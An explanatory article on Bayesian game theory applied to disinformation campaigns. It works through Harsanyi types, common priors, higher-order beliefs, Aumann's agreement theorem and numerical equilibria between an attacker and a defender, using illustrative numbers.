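# Bayesian games of attack and defence against disinformation campaigns

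## What is a Bayesian game between a disinformation attacker and a defender?

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several parties make choices that affect one another, while each is unsure what the others know, want or believe. Game theorists developed it in the 1960s, partly with arms control in mind, and have since applied it to auctions, bargaining and security. In the version that deals with disinformation, an attacker decides whether to run a campaign of false information and how hard to push it, and a defender decides how much to spend on limiting the damage.

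Suppose an epidemic has broken out and a foreign state is considering flooding the country's social networks with false health claims, such as that the available vaccine is dangerous. If enough people believe them, more people will fall ill and the hospitals will fill up. The government can pay for early debunking, but it won't get that money back if no campaign comes. Neither side knows whether the campaign would succeed, and each has its own private estimate of the odds.

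Something close to this happened in the Philippines. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by TimesLIVE, reports that the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to sow doubt about vaccines and other aid from China at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter. The posts disparaged face masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first vaccine to become available in the country. The Reuters reporter Schectman told Democracy Now! that measuring the campaign's effect is impossible, and before such a campaign starts, both sides can only estimate what its effect will be.

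### The pieces of the game

Disinformation is false or biased information that someone spreads in order to mislead. *A game of information* (2026), a mathematical paper on contests over what people believe, similarly defines it as a bias that a sender adds on purpose to misguide the receiver, and treats rumours, speculation and honest misunderstandings as ordinary noise. Intent matters because a defence can only deter someone who weighs the gains and losses of misleading people. A foreign ministry, for example, can decide that a campaign is not worth the trouble.

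The *players* are the attacker and the defender, and each has a set of *actions* it can take. In this simple example, the attacker either attacks or holds back, and the defender either funds debunking or does not. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, after subtracting that player's costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful campaign is worth 10 to the attacker and does 10 of damage to the defender, and that debunking cuts both figures to 4. A campaign costs 3 to run and debunking costs 2.

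| Attacker | Defender | Does the campaign take hold? | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | does nothing | no campaign | 0 | 0 |
| holds back | debunks | no campaign | 0 | −2 |
| attacks | does nothing | yes | 7 | −10 |
| attacks | does nothing | no | −3 | 0 |
| attacks | debunks | yes | 1 | −6 |
| attacks | debunks | no | −3 | −2 |

The third column is the *shared random event*: an uncertain outcome on which the payoffs of both players depend. Each player privately gives it a probability, its *estimate*. Write p_A for the attacker's estimate and p_D for the defender's. They are two opinions about the same event and can differ widely. (In fuller notation the defender's estimate is p_D(θ | d, a), the probability of outcome θ if the defender picks defence d and the attacker picks attack a. In the example debunking reduces the harm and leaves the odds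 alone, so one number per player is enough.)

A player's *expected utility* is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, with each payoff weighted by the probability the player gives that outcome. An attacker who faces no defence has an expected utility of 10p_A − 3 from a campaign, which is positive if p_A is above 0.3. If the defender is certain to debunk, the attacker's expected utility is 4p_A − 3, which is positive only if p_A is above 0.75. Game theorists call such a threshold a *cutoff*, the value of a player's estimate above which that player acts. The defender also has a cutoff. If an attack is certain, the defender's expected loss is 10p_D from doing nothing and 2 + 4p_D from debunking, so debunking is better if p_D is above one third.

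Estimates change with evidence, and *Bayes' rule* gives the size of the change. Suppose that experience from earlier epidemics puts the chance that such a campaign takes hold at 40 per cent. The government then commissions a survey of how readily people believe health rumours. In countries where a campaign would take hold, such surveys come back alarming 75 per cent of the time; elsewhere they do so 25 per cent of the time. If the survey is alarming, the government should compare the two ways in which that could have come about:

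p_D = (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3.

After a reassuring survey, the same calculation gives 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. One survey therefore moves the government's belief well above or well below its cutoff, and the foreign state does not see the result.

### Harsanyi's construction

An attacker with an estimate of 0.5 would attack a country that does nothing but not one that debunks. He therefore has to guess what the government will do, which depends on p_D, on what the government thinks about p_A, and so on up a chain of estimates about estimates. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, saw this endless regress as the basic reason theorists had made so little progress with games whose players do not fully know the rules. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues,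 1994), such games were a major topic of a project for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for which the mathematician Harold Kuhn hired John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten as consultants in the early 1960s.

Harsanyi's solution, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968, assumes that every player assigns probabilities to whatever he does not know and maximises his expected payoff. Harsanyi calls each possible combination of a player's private aims, resources, information and probabilities a *type*. He then imagines that chance moves first and draws a type for every player from one joint probability distribution. All players know that distribution, but each sees only his own type. Not knowing another player's beliefs then means not having seen which type chance drew for him. Game theorists already knew how to analyse this situation, which is that of a card player who cannot see his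 opponents' hands.

Private estimates fit into this scheme. When a fact is unknown to all the players, Harsanyi has each player average over it using his own probabilities. Whether the campaign would take hold is such a fact. If the attacker thinks it would with probability p_A, his average payoff from an unopposed campaign is 10p_A − 3. A government that does not know p_A therefore does not know the attacker's payoffs, so p_A is part of his type.

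The distribution from which chance draws is the *common prior*: one probability distribution over events and types from which all players start, and which all know they share. Here is one for the epidemic. Suppose that the foreign state, too, has run a test, a small pilot with a few fake accounts. It is as reliable as the government's survey, and its errors are unrelated to the survey's. Imagine 400 countries in which the story might play out:

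| Government's survey | Attacker's pilot | Campaign would take hold | Campaign would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarming | promising | 90 | 15 |
| alarming | poor | 30 | 45 |
| reassuring | promising | 30 | 45 |
| reassuring | poor | 10 | 135 |

Both sides know this table. The government also knows its survey result, and the foreign state knows its pilot result. The survey is alarming in 180 of the 400 countries, and the campaign would take hold in 120 of those, which is the same two thirds that Bayes' rule gave.

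The standard prediction of how the players will act builds on John Nash's idea, as Harsanyi put it at the seminar, that every player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. When players have types, a strategy is a plan that depends on the type. *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, describes it as a function of the player's type. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* gives every type of every player a plan such that no type gains by changing only its own plan. In the equilibrium of the epidemic game, the foreign state attacks only after a promising pilot, and the government debunks only after an alarming survey.

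The table is enough to check this. After a poor pilot, the campaign would take hold in 40 of 220 countries, so even with no defence it would earn 400 and cost 660. The attacker therefore holds back whatever the government does. A reassured government can work this out. It meets a successful attack in at most 30 of its 220 countries, so debunking would save at most 180 and cost 440, and it does nothing. An attacker with a promising pilot has 180 countries to consider. He earns 4 in each of the 90 where the campaign takes hold against debunking and 10 in each of the 30 where it takes hold unopposed. The total is 660 and the cost is 540, so he attacks. The alarmed government then debunks, because this saves 6 in each of those 90 countries, or 540 in all, and costs 360. Since each step follows from the one before, this game has no other equilibrium. Other games can have several. According to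 the Brown notes, a game with finitely many players, actions and types always has at least one, though the players may have to choose at random between actions.

The lottery is only a modelling device, because no government starts out ignorant of its own opinions and then receives them by chance. Harsanyi conceded that his model makes an unrealistic assumption here, since a player seems to exist for a moment before his type does. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the random draw a metaphor, since for the analysis of equilibrium it is only "as if" the players had started out equally ignorant and then learned their types.

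The Brown notes describe the common prior as a strong assumption because it implies that the players' beliefs differ only when their information does. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis on computer security, makes the same point about security games of this family, in which the players understand the game in the same way and differ only in what they have observed. In the epidemic game, the foreign state and the government would agree exactly on the odds if they shared their test results. Harsanyi knew that some sets of beliefs fit no common prior. He called games with such beliefs inconsistent and treated them in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*. Whether adversaries who try to deceive each other can share a prior is still disputed.

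### Hidden moves and hidden beliefs

*Imperfect information* means that a player does not know what the other has done. *Incomplete information* means that a player does not know the rules of the game in Harsanyi's broad sense, which includes the other's payoffs, resources and information. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, gives the usual shorter definition of incomplete information as uncertainty about payoffs. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because Harsanyi's construction converts incomplete information into imperfect information by adding chance as a player whose move the others cannot fully see. The important distinction is whether the modeller included hidden beliefs in the game.

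The epidemic game without its surveys and pilots shows the difference. Suppose both sides put the odds at 0.5, and both know it. If the government is sure to debunk, the attacker prefers to hold back; if he holds back, the government prefers to save its money; if it saves its money, he attacks. In the only equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability two thirds and the government debunks with probability two thirds, which leaves each indifferent between its two actions. Each player is uncertain only about the other's move, because each already knows the other's beliefs.

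Many published games of attack and defence leave out uncertainty about the opponent's payoffs or beliefs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) review work on attackers who tamper with the data of automated systems such as spam filters. They find that most of it assumes the players' parameters are common knowledge, which is doubtful where adversaries try to conceal information. Games about false information often start from the same assumption. In *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (2018), an attacker picks channels for false messages and a defender tries to reach the same voters. In the baseline game, both sides know all the payoffs and hide only their choice of channels. An extension adds uncertainty about the payoffs. In the "game of disinformation" in *A game of information*, one player releases tainted information at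 a constant rate, and the other can undo the bias by releasing information faster, without guessing what the opponent believes.

Labels are a poor guide to the kind of uncertainty a paper models. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), which studies intruders in computer networks, calls one of its cases "imperfect information". In that case, the attacker acts on a probabilistic belief about where the defences are, and the defender does not know what that belief is. By Harsanyi's definitions, the defender has incomplete information, and its position is similar to that of a government that has to guess at a foreign state's estimate.

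### Who moves first, and who sees it

The same payoffs can lead to different behaviour depending on the order of play. The simplest case is a simultaneous game, in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. For example, a foreign state and a health ministry are playing a simultaneous game if the state builds up fake accounts in secret while the ministry sets a confidential budget.

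In a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move before choosing his own. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) uses this order for firms that install security controls which an attacker can inspect before he strikes. It also adds a longer variant in which the defender acts again to recover from a successful attack. Letting the attacker see the defence can help the defender. In the game where both sides are known to put the odds at 0.5, the government loses 3.33 on average if the two sides choose simultaneously. If it funds debunking openly, the attacker sees that a campaign would earn him 2 and cost him 3, so he holds back and the government loses only the 2 it spent. This gain depends on the attacker's estimate. Had he put the odds at 0.8, he would have attacked anyway, and a government that did not know this could have funded debunking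 without deterring him.

In the remaining arrangement, which can be combined with either order of moves, one side holds private information during play. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) models an attacker moving across a map towards one of two possible targets. Both sides know the prior odds, but only the attacker knows which target is real. The defender updates her belief by Bayes' rule after each of his steps, which gives him a reason to take a misleading route. A visible defence can also reveal the defender's private information. If a government debunks only after an alarming survey, any observer can infer from the debunking that the survey was alarming.

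The harm one side's private information does to the other depends on what the other side knows about it. In the 2018 election game, the attacker's payoff was virtually unchanged when the defender was uncertain about the payoffs but knew their probability distribution. When the defender knew only a range of possible values, the attacker's payoff rose in proportion to the size of that range. The defender could therefore gain substantially by collecting enough data to estimate the distribution, even if the attacker still knew more.

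## How does each side estimate what the other believes?

In the epidemic game, a government with an alarming survey puts the probability of a successful campaign at two thirds. It also needs to estimate what probability the foreign state assigns, which it can do from the table of 400 countries. The survey is alarming in 180 countries. In 105 of them the foreign state's pilot was promising, so the foreign state also puts the probability at two thirds. In the other 75 the pilot was poor, and the foreign state puts it at 0.18. The government cannot tell which of these groups its country is in, so it gives probability 0.58 to the foreign state's estimate being two thirds and 0.42 to it being 0.18.

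Those two probabilities make up the government's *second-order estimate*, a probability distribution over the other player's estimate. Its own figure of two thirds is its first-order estimate. The foreign state also has a second-order estimate, the government has an estimate of that, and so on without end. Game theorists call the estimates from the second order up *higher-order beliefs*, and a player's whole sequence of estimates a *belief hierarchy*.

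### Putting a whole hierarchy into a type

A simpler game shows the structure better. The event has a prior probability of 1/2. The defender and the attacker each see one private signal, high or low, that is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A defender with a high signal estimates the odds at 0.70. Her beliefs about the attacker are as follows:

| | Campaign would take hold | Campaign would fail | Total |
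|---|---|---|---|
| His signal is high (he estimates 0.7) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| His signal is low (he estimates 0.3) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

The right-hand column is her second-order estimate. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on pricing information, defines a second-order belief in full as a joint distribution over the event and the other player's first-order belief, which here is the whole table. She needs the whole table because his estimate is evidence about the event. If he attacks only after a high signal, the campaigns she faces take hold with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84, so a defender who planned for 0.70 would underestimate them. The table must also be *coherent*, meaning that its bottom row must reproduce her first-order estimate.

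Harsanyi meant a player's type to capture the player's entire infinite hierarchy of beliefs, but it was not obvious that a type could do this without leaving out some further belief. Mathematicians settled the question in the 1980s by building the hierarchy one level at a time and keeping only the sequences of beliefs that are coherent at every level and in which each player also takes the others to be coherent. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that each resulting hierarchy is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other players' hierarchies, so a modeller never has to add another layer. They also proved that a game with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind.

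*Data as Commodity* describes the full space of belief hierarchies as the correct general answer but useless for computation, since the second level is already a space of distributions on a continuum and the third is a space of distributions on that. Modellers therefore choose a few types and a prior, which together determine the hierarchy. According to lecture notes on Bayesian games from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a Harsanyi type space generates an infinite hierarchy for each type, and that hierarchy is consistent by construction. In the signal game, the prior and one accuracy figure determine every belief at every level.

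Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, takes a similar approach to games that unfold over time, in which every move changes what the opponent learns. In his poker example, he describes what each player believes about the order of the shuffled deck and how that belief depends on the true order, instead of listing what each player believes about the other's hand and the other's beliefs. Higher-order beliefs then come from combining these dependencies. He considers this a better basis for approximation than cutting off the hierarchy of beliefs after k steps.

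### Why the chain returns to the prior

The defender with a high signal expects the attacker's estimate to be, on average,

0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.532.

The next step is her estimate of his estimate of hers. By symmetry, an attacker with a high signal expects her estimate to be 0.532, and an attacker with a low signal expects 0.468. She does not know which he is, so she averages again:

0.58 × 0.532 + 0.42 × 0.468 = 0.505.

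She is fairly alarmed, but she expects him to think she is almost neutral. Another step gives 0.501. Each step keeps only 16 per cent of the previous distance from 1/2, because her probability that their signals match (0.58) exceeds her probability that they don't (0.42) by 0.16.

The same thing happens in far more complicated games. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, illustrates this with two economists, Eve and Adam. Someone asks Eve what return she expects on IBM stock, then asks Adam what he expects Eve's answer was, then asks Eve what she expects Adam replied, and so on. A second chain starts with Adam. Samet assumed a finite number of possible states and players who never give the true state probability zero. He proved that both chains converge and that their limits are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and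 so on. Eve and Adam have a common prior if and only if the two chains reach the same limit for every quantity. In that case the limit is the expected value under the common prior.

His proof treats the players' beliefs as a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A counter that starts on the defender's high signal jumps to the attacker's high signal with probability 0.58 and to the attacker's low signal with probability 0.42. It then jumps back to one of the defender's signals with the probabilities the attacker would assign, and so on. After many jumps, its starting point makes no difference. It lands on high and low equally often, as the prior implies, so the average of the estimates, 0.7 after a high signal and 0.3 after a low one, is 1/2. This average equals the common prior because, under Bayes' rule, each player's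 possible estimates average to that prior when weighted by their prior probabilities.

When some information is public, the chain converges to the expected value given that information rather than to the original prior (Morris 2002, *Notes on Iterated Expectations*). For instance, if both sides have read the same published poll, the chain settles at the odds given that poll.

Samet's condition can also be used to test for a common prior from the players' current beliefs alone. Suppose both sides agree that the signals are right 70 per cent of the time, but the defender started from a probability of 0.5 and the attacker from 0.2, and each knows where the other started. A chain that begins with the defender's estimate settles at 0.46 and one that begins with the attacker's settles at 0.23, so no common prior can produce these beliefs.

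Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, show that if the players agree on what the signals mean, and one player's signal is sufficiently worse than the others', the chain ends close to that player's prior. In the example, raising the attacker's accuracy to 99 per cent moves the two limits to 0.50 and 0.48, both close to the defender's prior. The attacker's estimate now follows his signal so closely that his prior has almost no effect, while the defender's estimate still depends heavily on hers. Golub and Morris studied people who want to act alike, which attackers and defenders do not, but the chain is calculated in the same way.

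The chain of expectations can fail to converge when each player rules out what the other believes. In an example of Morris's, one player is certain that their two signals always match and the other is certain that they are always opposite, so the chain alternates between two values forever. Di Tillio, in *Iterated Expectations with Common Beliefs*, traces such failures to players who may give probability zero to the state they are actually in. Hellman (2011), in *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors*, extended Samet's theorem to some infinite sets of states by using the running average of the chain instead of the chain itself. The original theorem is enough for a model with a few types in which players never give probability zero to the state they are in.

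### A better-informed attacker

Now let the attacker's signal be right 90 per cent of the time, and let the defender know this. Her own signal is still right 70 per cent of the time, and it is high. She gives 0.66 to his signal being high too, in which case he estimates 0.9, and 0.34 to its being low, in which case he estimates 0.1. Her mean estimate of his estimate is

0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.628.

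This is much closer to her own 0.70 than the 0.532 she expected of an attacker with the weaker signal. The general formula for this example, if his signal is right with probability q, is

mean of his estimate = (1 − α) × 1/2 + α × 0.70, where α = (2q − 1)².

If q is 0.5, his signal is uninformative, so α is 0 and she expects him to stay at the prior. If q is 1, he knows whether the campaign would take hold, so his estimate is either 0 or 1. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it would, so she expects his estimate to be 0.70 on average.

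*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) proves a general version of this result. Two people start with different beliefs, and each knows the other's. Each expects better evidence to bring the other's average estimate closer to their own starting belief. This is true of any evidence about a yes-or-no event, such as whether a campaign takes hold. For quantities with more than two possible values, the theorem needs conditions on how the two beliefs differ and on how the evidence bears on the quantity. In the signal game, the starting beliefs are the defender's 0.70 and the attacker's 1/2.

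Kartik and colleagues also apply the result to falsification. A sender who can spend resources to make himself look better than he is gains less from doing so when the receiver has good information from other sources, because he expects that information to correct more of the false impression.

The chain of estimates still goes back to 1/2, though more slowly at first. Her estimate of his estimate of her estimate is 0.520, compared with 0.505 before.

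### What sets the width

To judge how sure she can be, the defender needs the *width* of her second-order estimate (how spread out it is), because the mean is a poor guide. The table gives this width as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the mean. In every row she has a high signal that is right 70 per cent of the time.

| What she knows about his signal | His possible estimates, with her probability for each | Mean | Width |
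|---|---|---|---|
| worthless | 0.5 (certain) | 0.50 | 0 |
| right 70% of the time | 0.7 (0.58), 0.3 (0.42) | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| right 70%, and a copy of hers half the time | 0.7 (0.79), 0.3 (0.21) | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| right 80% | 0.8 (0.62), 0.2 (0.38) | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| right 70% or 90%, equally likely | 0.9 (0.33), 0.7 (0.29), 0.3 (0.21), 0.1 (0.17) | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| right 90% | 0.9 (0.66), 0.1 (0.34) | 0.63 | 0.38 |
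| always right | 1 (0.70), 0 (0.30) | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The quality of the attacker's information has the largest effect on the defender's estimate of his belief. A better-informed attacker is closer to her view on average, but she is less sure what he thinks, because he reacts strongly to evidence she has not seen. This matters for her choice because an attacker who expects debunking will attack only if his estimate is above 0.75. In the 90 per cent row, the mean is 0.63, which is below this threshold, but she gives probability 0.66 to his estimate being 0.9, at which he would attack.

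Better information of her own would help her little. Even if she knew for certain that the campaign would take hold, and he had the 70 per cent signal, the width would fall only from 0.197 to 0.183, because she still would not know which signal he had received.

*Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (Miehling, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which an attacker chooses between a target with a known reward and a target whose success rate only the defender knows. Before choosing, the attacker gets one private sample from the uncertain target. The defender does not see the result, but she knows how likely each result was. Suppose the true success rate is 0.7 and the attacker initially treats every rate as equally likely. He estimates the rate at 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure, so the defender assigns probability 0.7 to his estimate being 2/3.

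The attacker's prior matters as well, because the width of the defender's second-order estimate depends on how far the evidence she cannot see could have moved him. If he was already as confident in a rate of one half as if he had seen about a hundred samples, that evidence would move him by only 0.005 in either direction, and her estimate would have almost no width.

Shared sources make the second-order estimate narrower. In the signal game the two signals are related only because both depend on the truth, but in practice the two sides may read the same opinion polls or buy data from the same firm. The third row of the table shows the case where his signal repeats hers half the time, without either side knowing when. The probability that their signals match rises from 0.58 to 0.79, and the width falls to 0.16. The chain also returns to the prior more slowly, with her estimate of his estimate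 of hers now at 0.567. If his signal always repeated hers, and both knew it, she would know his estimate exactly.

If the defender is unsure how good the attacker's information is, his estimate has more possible values from her point of view. When his signal is equally likely to be the weak one or the strong one, there are four possible values and the width is 0.31. That is only slightly more than the 0.29 for an attacker whose signal she knows to be right 80 per cent of the time. In this example, the quality of his information matters much more than her doubt about it. The doubt has a greater effect when the two sides hear each other's estimates and have to decide how much to learn from them.

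### When the two sides openly disagree

Suppose a foreign spokesman says that a country's people no longer trust their health ministry and will believe almost anything, and its government replies that trust is high. If the two sides share a prior, whether both can be sincere depends on exactly what each knows about the other.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal, even if the two have quite different information. The proof starts from the smallest set of situations that both people commonly know they are in. This set divides into pieces, one for each thing the first person might have learned. Her estimate must be the same in every piece, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge, so it equals the probability of the event across the whole set.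 By the same argument, so does the second person's estimate. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability across the whole set, so the two estimates are equal.

The theorem also follows from Samet's. If both estimates are common knowledge, a chain that starts with either one stays at that value. A common prior requires the two chains to have the same limit, so the estimates must be equal.

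The attacker and defender can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations, here numbered 1 to 4, and an event that occurs in 1 and 4. The attacker learns only whether he is in one of the first two situations or one of the last two. The defender learns only whether she is in situation 4. The true situation is 1. He estimates the event's probability as 1/2, she estimates it as 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. They still disagree because she cannot rule out situation 3, in which he would not know whether her estimate was 1/3 or 1.

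If they state their figures aloud, the disagreement ends. When she says "one third", it becomes public that the situation is not 4. In situation 3, his estimate would now drop to zero. He repeats "one half", so she can rule out 3, and she changes her estimate to one half as well.

Two people who exchange estimates take longer to agree when they doubt the quality of each other's information. Aumann imagines two people who both start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, one getting heads and the other tails, and they estimate the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each tosses the coin four times without knowing how many tosses the other made. If one gets three heads and the other three tails, they again announce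 2/3 and 1/3. Neither can tell whether the other's figure is based on one toss or many, so each may give more weight to his own. By Aumann's result, they keep revising and announcing their estimates until the figures are equal.

The conclusion does not require perfect common knowledge. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure how far two people are from common knowledge and prove that this distance limits how much they can disagree. Their results cover exchanges over a noisy channel, where neither person can be completely sure what the other heard.

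Aumann's example of how estimates become common knowledge is two people who tell each other their estimates "and trust each other". Trust is much weaker between enemies. Each side gains if the other thinks the attacker's campaign is hopeless, so neither has much reason to believe what the other announces, and a public quarrel about the odds is compatible with a common prior. The defender should treat the spokesman's statement as a move in the game and ask which types of attacker would make it, though the answer may tell her very little about what the attacker believes.

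If the disagreement is sincere, and both sides know it in the full sense, something else must explain it. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) separates the theorem's assumptions into four conditions: both sides reason consistently, they are certain of their own beliefs, they count whatever they treat as certain as part of their information, and they form the same probabilities whenever they look at the same situation. Rival governments seem most likely to violate the last condition, which plays the role of the common prior. Aumann saw that his theorem could be read as evidence against Harsanyi's view that people should disagree only when they have different information, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree "heartily". He did not think this evidence conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning,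 like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented.

By a theorem of Kartik and colleagues, two sides with different priors can each expect the same evidence to move the other towards their own view. Suppose the defender assigns a claim a probability of 0.3 and the attacker assigns it 0.8, each knows the other's figure, and a poll that is right 90 per cent of the time will soon be published. The defender expects the poll to lower the attacker's estimate to 0.53 on average, while the attacker expects it to raise the defender's to 0.60.

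## How does equilibrium change when each side is less sure of the other's estimate?

It is hard to guess how a defender's doubt about what the attacker thinks will affect her decision to spend money on defence, because the attacker knows about her doubt and adjusts to it, and she adjusts to him in turn. It is safer to solve a small game completely and then vary only the width of the second-order estimates, meaning how unsure each side is of the other's estimate. The game below is an original illustration with made-up numbers.

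If a campaign takes hold, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Launching costs 0.3 and defending costs 0.1. Defence halves the chance that the campaign takes hold, whereas debunking in the epidemic game reduced the harm without changing that chance. Both sides choose at the same time. The attacker's estimate of the chance that an undefended campaign would take hold is q_A, and the defender's is q_D.

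### When both estimates are known

Start with q_A = 0.45 and q_D = 0.5, and let both sides know both figures. They disagree slightly about the odds. Each side's expected payoff, by its own estimate, is as follows:

| | Defender defends | Defender does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker launches | attacker −0.075, defender −0.35 | attacker 0.15, defender −0.50 |
| Attacker holds back | attacker 0, defender −0.10 | attacker 0, defender 0 |

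As in the epidemic game without its surveys and pilots, no pair of definite choices is stable, so both sides randomise in equilibrium.

Let x be the probability that the defender defends and y the probability that the attacker launches. The attacker puts his overall chance of success at q_A(1 − x/2), since defence halves it and he meets a defence with probability x. He launches if

q_A(1 − x/2) > 0.3.

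The defender expects to lose y × q_D if she does nothing and y × q_D/2 + 0.1 if she defends, so she defends if

y × q_D > 0.2.

A player randomises only between options that are equally good, so both conditions must hold as equalities. With q_A = 0.45, the attacker's condition gives 1 − x/2 = 2/3, so x = 0.667. With q_D = 0.5, the defender's condition gives y = 0.400.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, solve a game of the same form. The attacker corrupts the data from which a network of cars learns to recognise false safety messages, and the defender can screen that data at a cost. Both sides know how often an attack succeeds with and without the defence. They randomise if an attack is profitable only against an undefended network and the defence is worth its cost when an attack is certain.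 The probability of an attack is then the cost of defending divided by the amount by which defending lowers the attack's success rate. Here that is 0.1/0.25, again 0.4.

In both games, the attacker launches and the defender defends just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Each side's probability of acting therefore depends on the other's numbers, so a player's doubt can change the other side's behaviour more than the player's own.

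### When the estimates are private

Now suppose the attacker's estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere within a distance w, the *spread*, of 0.45, and the defender's anywhere within w of 0.5. Both sides know these ranges, but each knows only its own estimate. The defender's second-order estimate is then a uniform distribution from 0.45 − w to 0.45 + w. Its standard deviation is 0.12 when the spread is 0.2 and 0.23 when the spread is 0.4. The second value is slightly higher than the standard deviation of 0.20 for the defender in the signal game who faced an attacker with a 70 per cent signal.

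Whatever the defender does, launching is more attractive to an attacker with a higher estimate. His best plan is therefore a *cutoff strategy*, in which he launches only if his estimate is above some cutoff a. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) use such strategies for two countries that each choose between an aggressive and a peaceful action, with each country's hostility known only to itself. They call an equilibrium a cutoff equilibrium if both sides use cutoff strategies, and consider it very natural because a more hostile country is then more likely to be aggressive.

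The attacker's cutoff is the estimate at which he is indifferent, and so is the defender's cutoff, d:

a = 0.3/(1 − x/2), d = 0.2/y.

The probability of a launch is the share of the attacker's range that lies above a, and the probability of defence is the share of the defender's range above d:

y = (0.45 + w − a)/2w, x = (0.5 + w − d)/2w.

For w = 0.2, substituting one pair of equations into the other gives 0.52u² − 0.385u + 0.03 = 0, where u = 1 − x/2. One root would make x greater than 1, and the other gives x = 0.696. The attacker's cutoff is then 0.3/0.652 = 0.46. His estimate can be anything from 0.25 to 0.65, and 47.4 per cent of that range lies above the cutoff, so y = 0.474. The defender's cutoff is 0.2/0.474 = 0.42, and 69.6 per cent of her range lies above it, which agrees with the value of x.

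If only one side is unsure, the side whose estimate is known has to go on randomising, while the other uses a cutoff. The full results are:

| Who is unsure of the other's estimate | Spread | Attacker's cutoff | Defender's cutoff | Defence, x | Launch, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | randomises | randomises | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.704 | 0.436 |
| both | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.696 | 0.474 |
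| both | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| both | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.637 | 0.512 |
| only the defender, of q_A | 0.2 | 0.49 | randomises | 0.776 | 0.400 |
| only the defender, of q_A | 0.4 | 0.53 | randomises | 0.868 | 0.400 |
| only the attacker, of q_D | 0.2 | randomises | 0.43 | 0.667 | 0.462 |
| only the attacker, of q_D | 0.4 | randomises | 0.37 | 0.667 | 0.545 |

### Why the figures move as they do

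When only the defender is unsure of the other side's estimate, she defends more often but faces just as many launches. If she still defended two thirds of the time, an attacker with the middle estimate of 0.45 would be indifferent, and the half of possible attackers with higher estimates would launch, whatever the spread. But her own estimate is known to be 0.5, so a launch probability of one half would make her defend every time, which would deter many of those attackers. The two sides are in equilibrium only when exactly 40 per cent of possible attackers launch. The indifferent attacker then has an above-average estimate, 0.49 if the spread is 0.2 and 0.53 if it is 0.4. More confident attackers take more defence to deter, so the probability of defending, x, rises to 0.776 at the smaller spread and 0.868 at the larger.

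The same reasoning applies when only the attacker is unsure. If he launched 40 per cent of the time, a defender with the middle estimate of 0.5 would be indifferent, so only half of the possible defenders would defend and he would want to launch every time. In equilibrium he must face a defence two thirds of the time, so the marginal defender must have a lower estimate, 0.43 or 0.37. Defence is worthwhile for her only if he launches more often, so the launch rate y rises to 0.462 or 0.545 respectively.

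When both sides are in doubt, the two effects interact. The attacker's doubt raises launches throughout. The defender's doubt raises defence only while fewer than half of the attackers launch, because only then is the marginal attacker more confident than average. Defence peaks at about 0.706, when the spread is around 0.13. At a spread of 0.3, exactly half of the attackers launch, the marginal attacker is back at 0.45, and defence is back at two thirds. At wider spreads, the marginal attacker is less confident than average, so slightly less defence is enough to deter him. Mutual doubt therefore increases defence at a spread of 0.2 but reduces it at 0.4, compared with a spread of 0.

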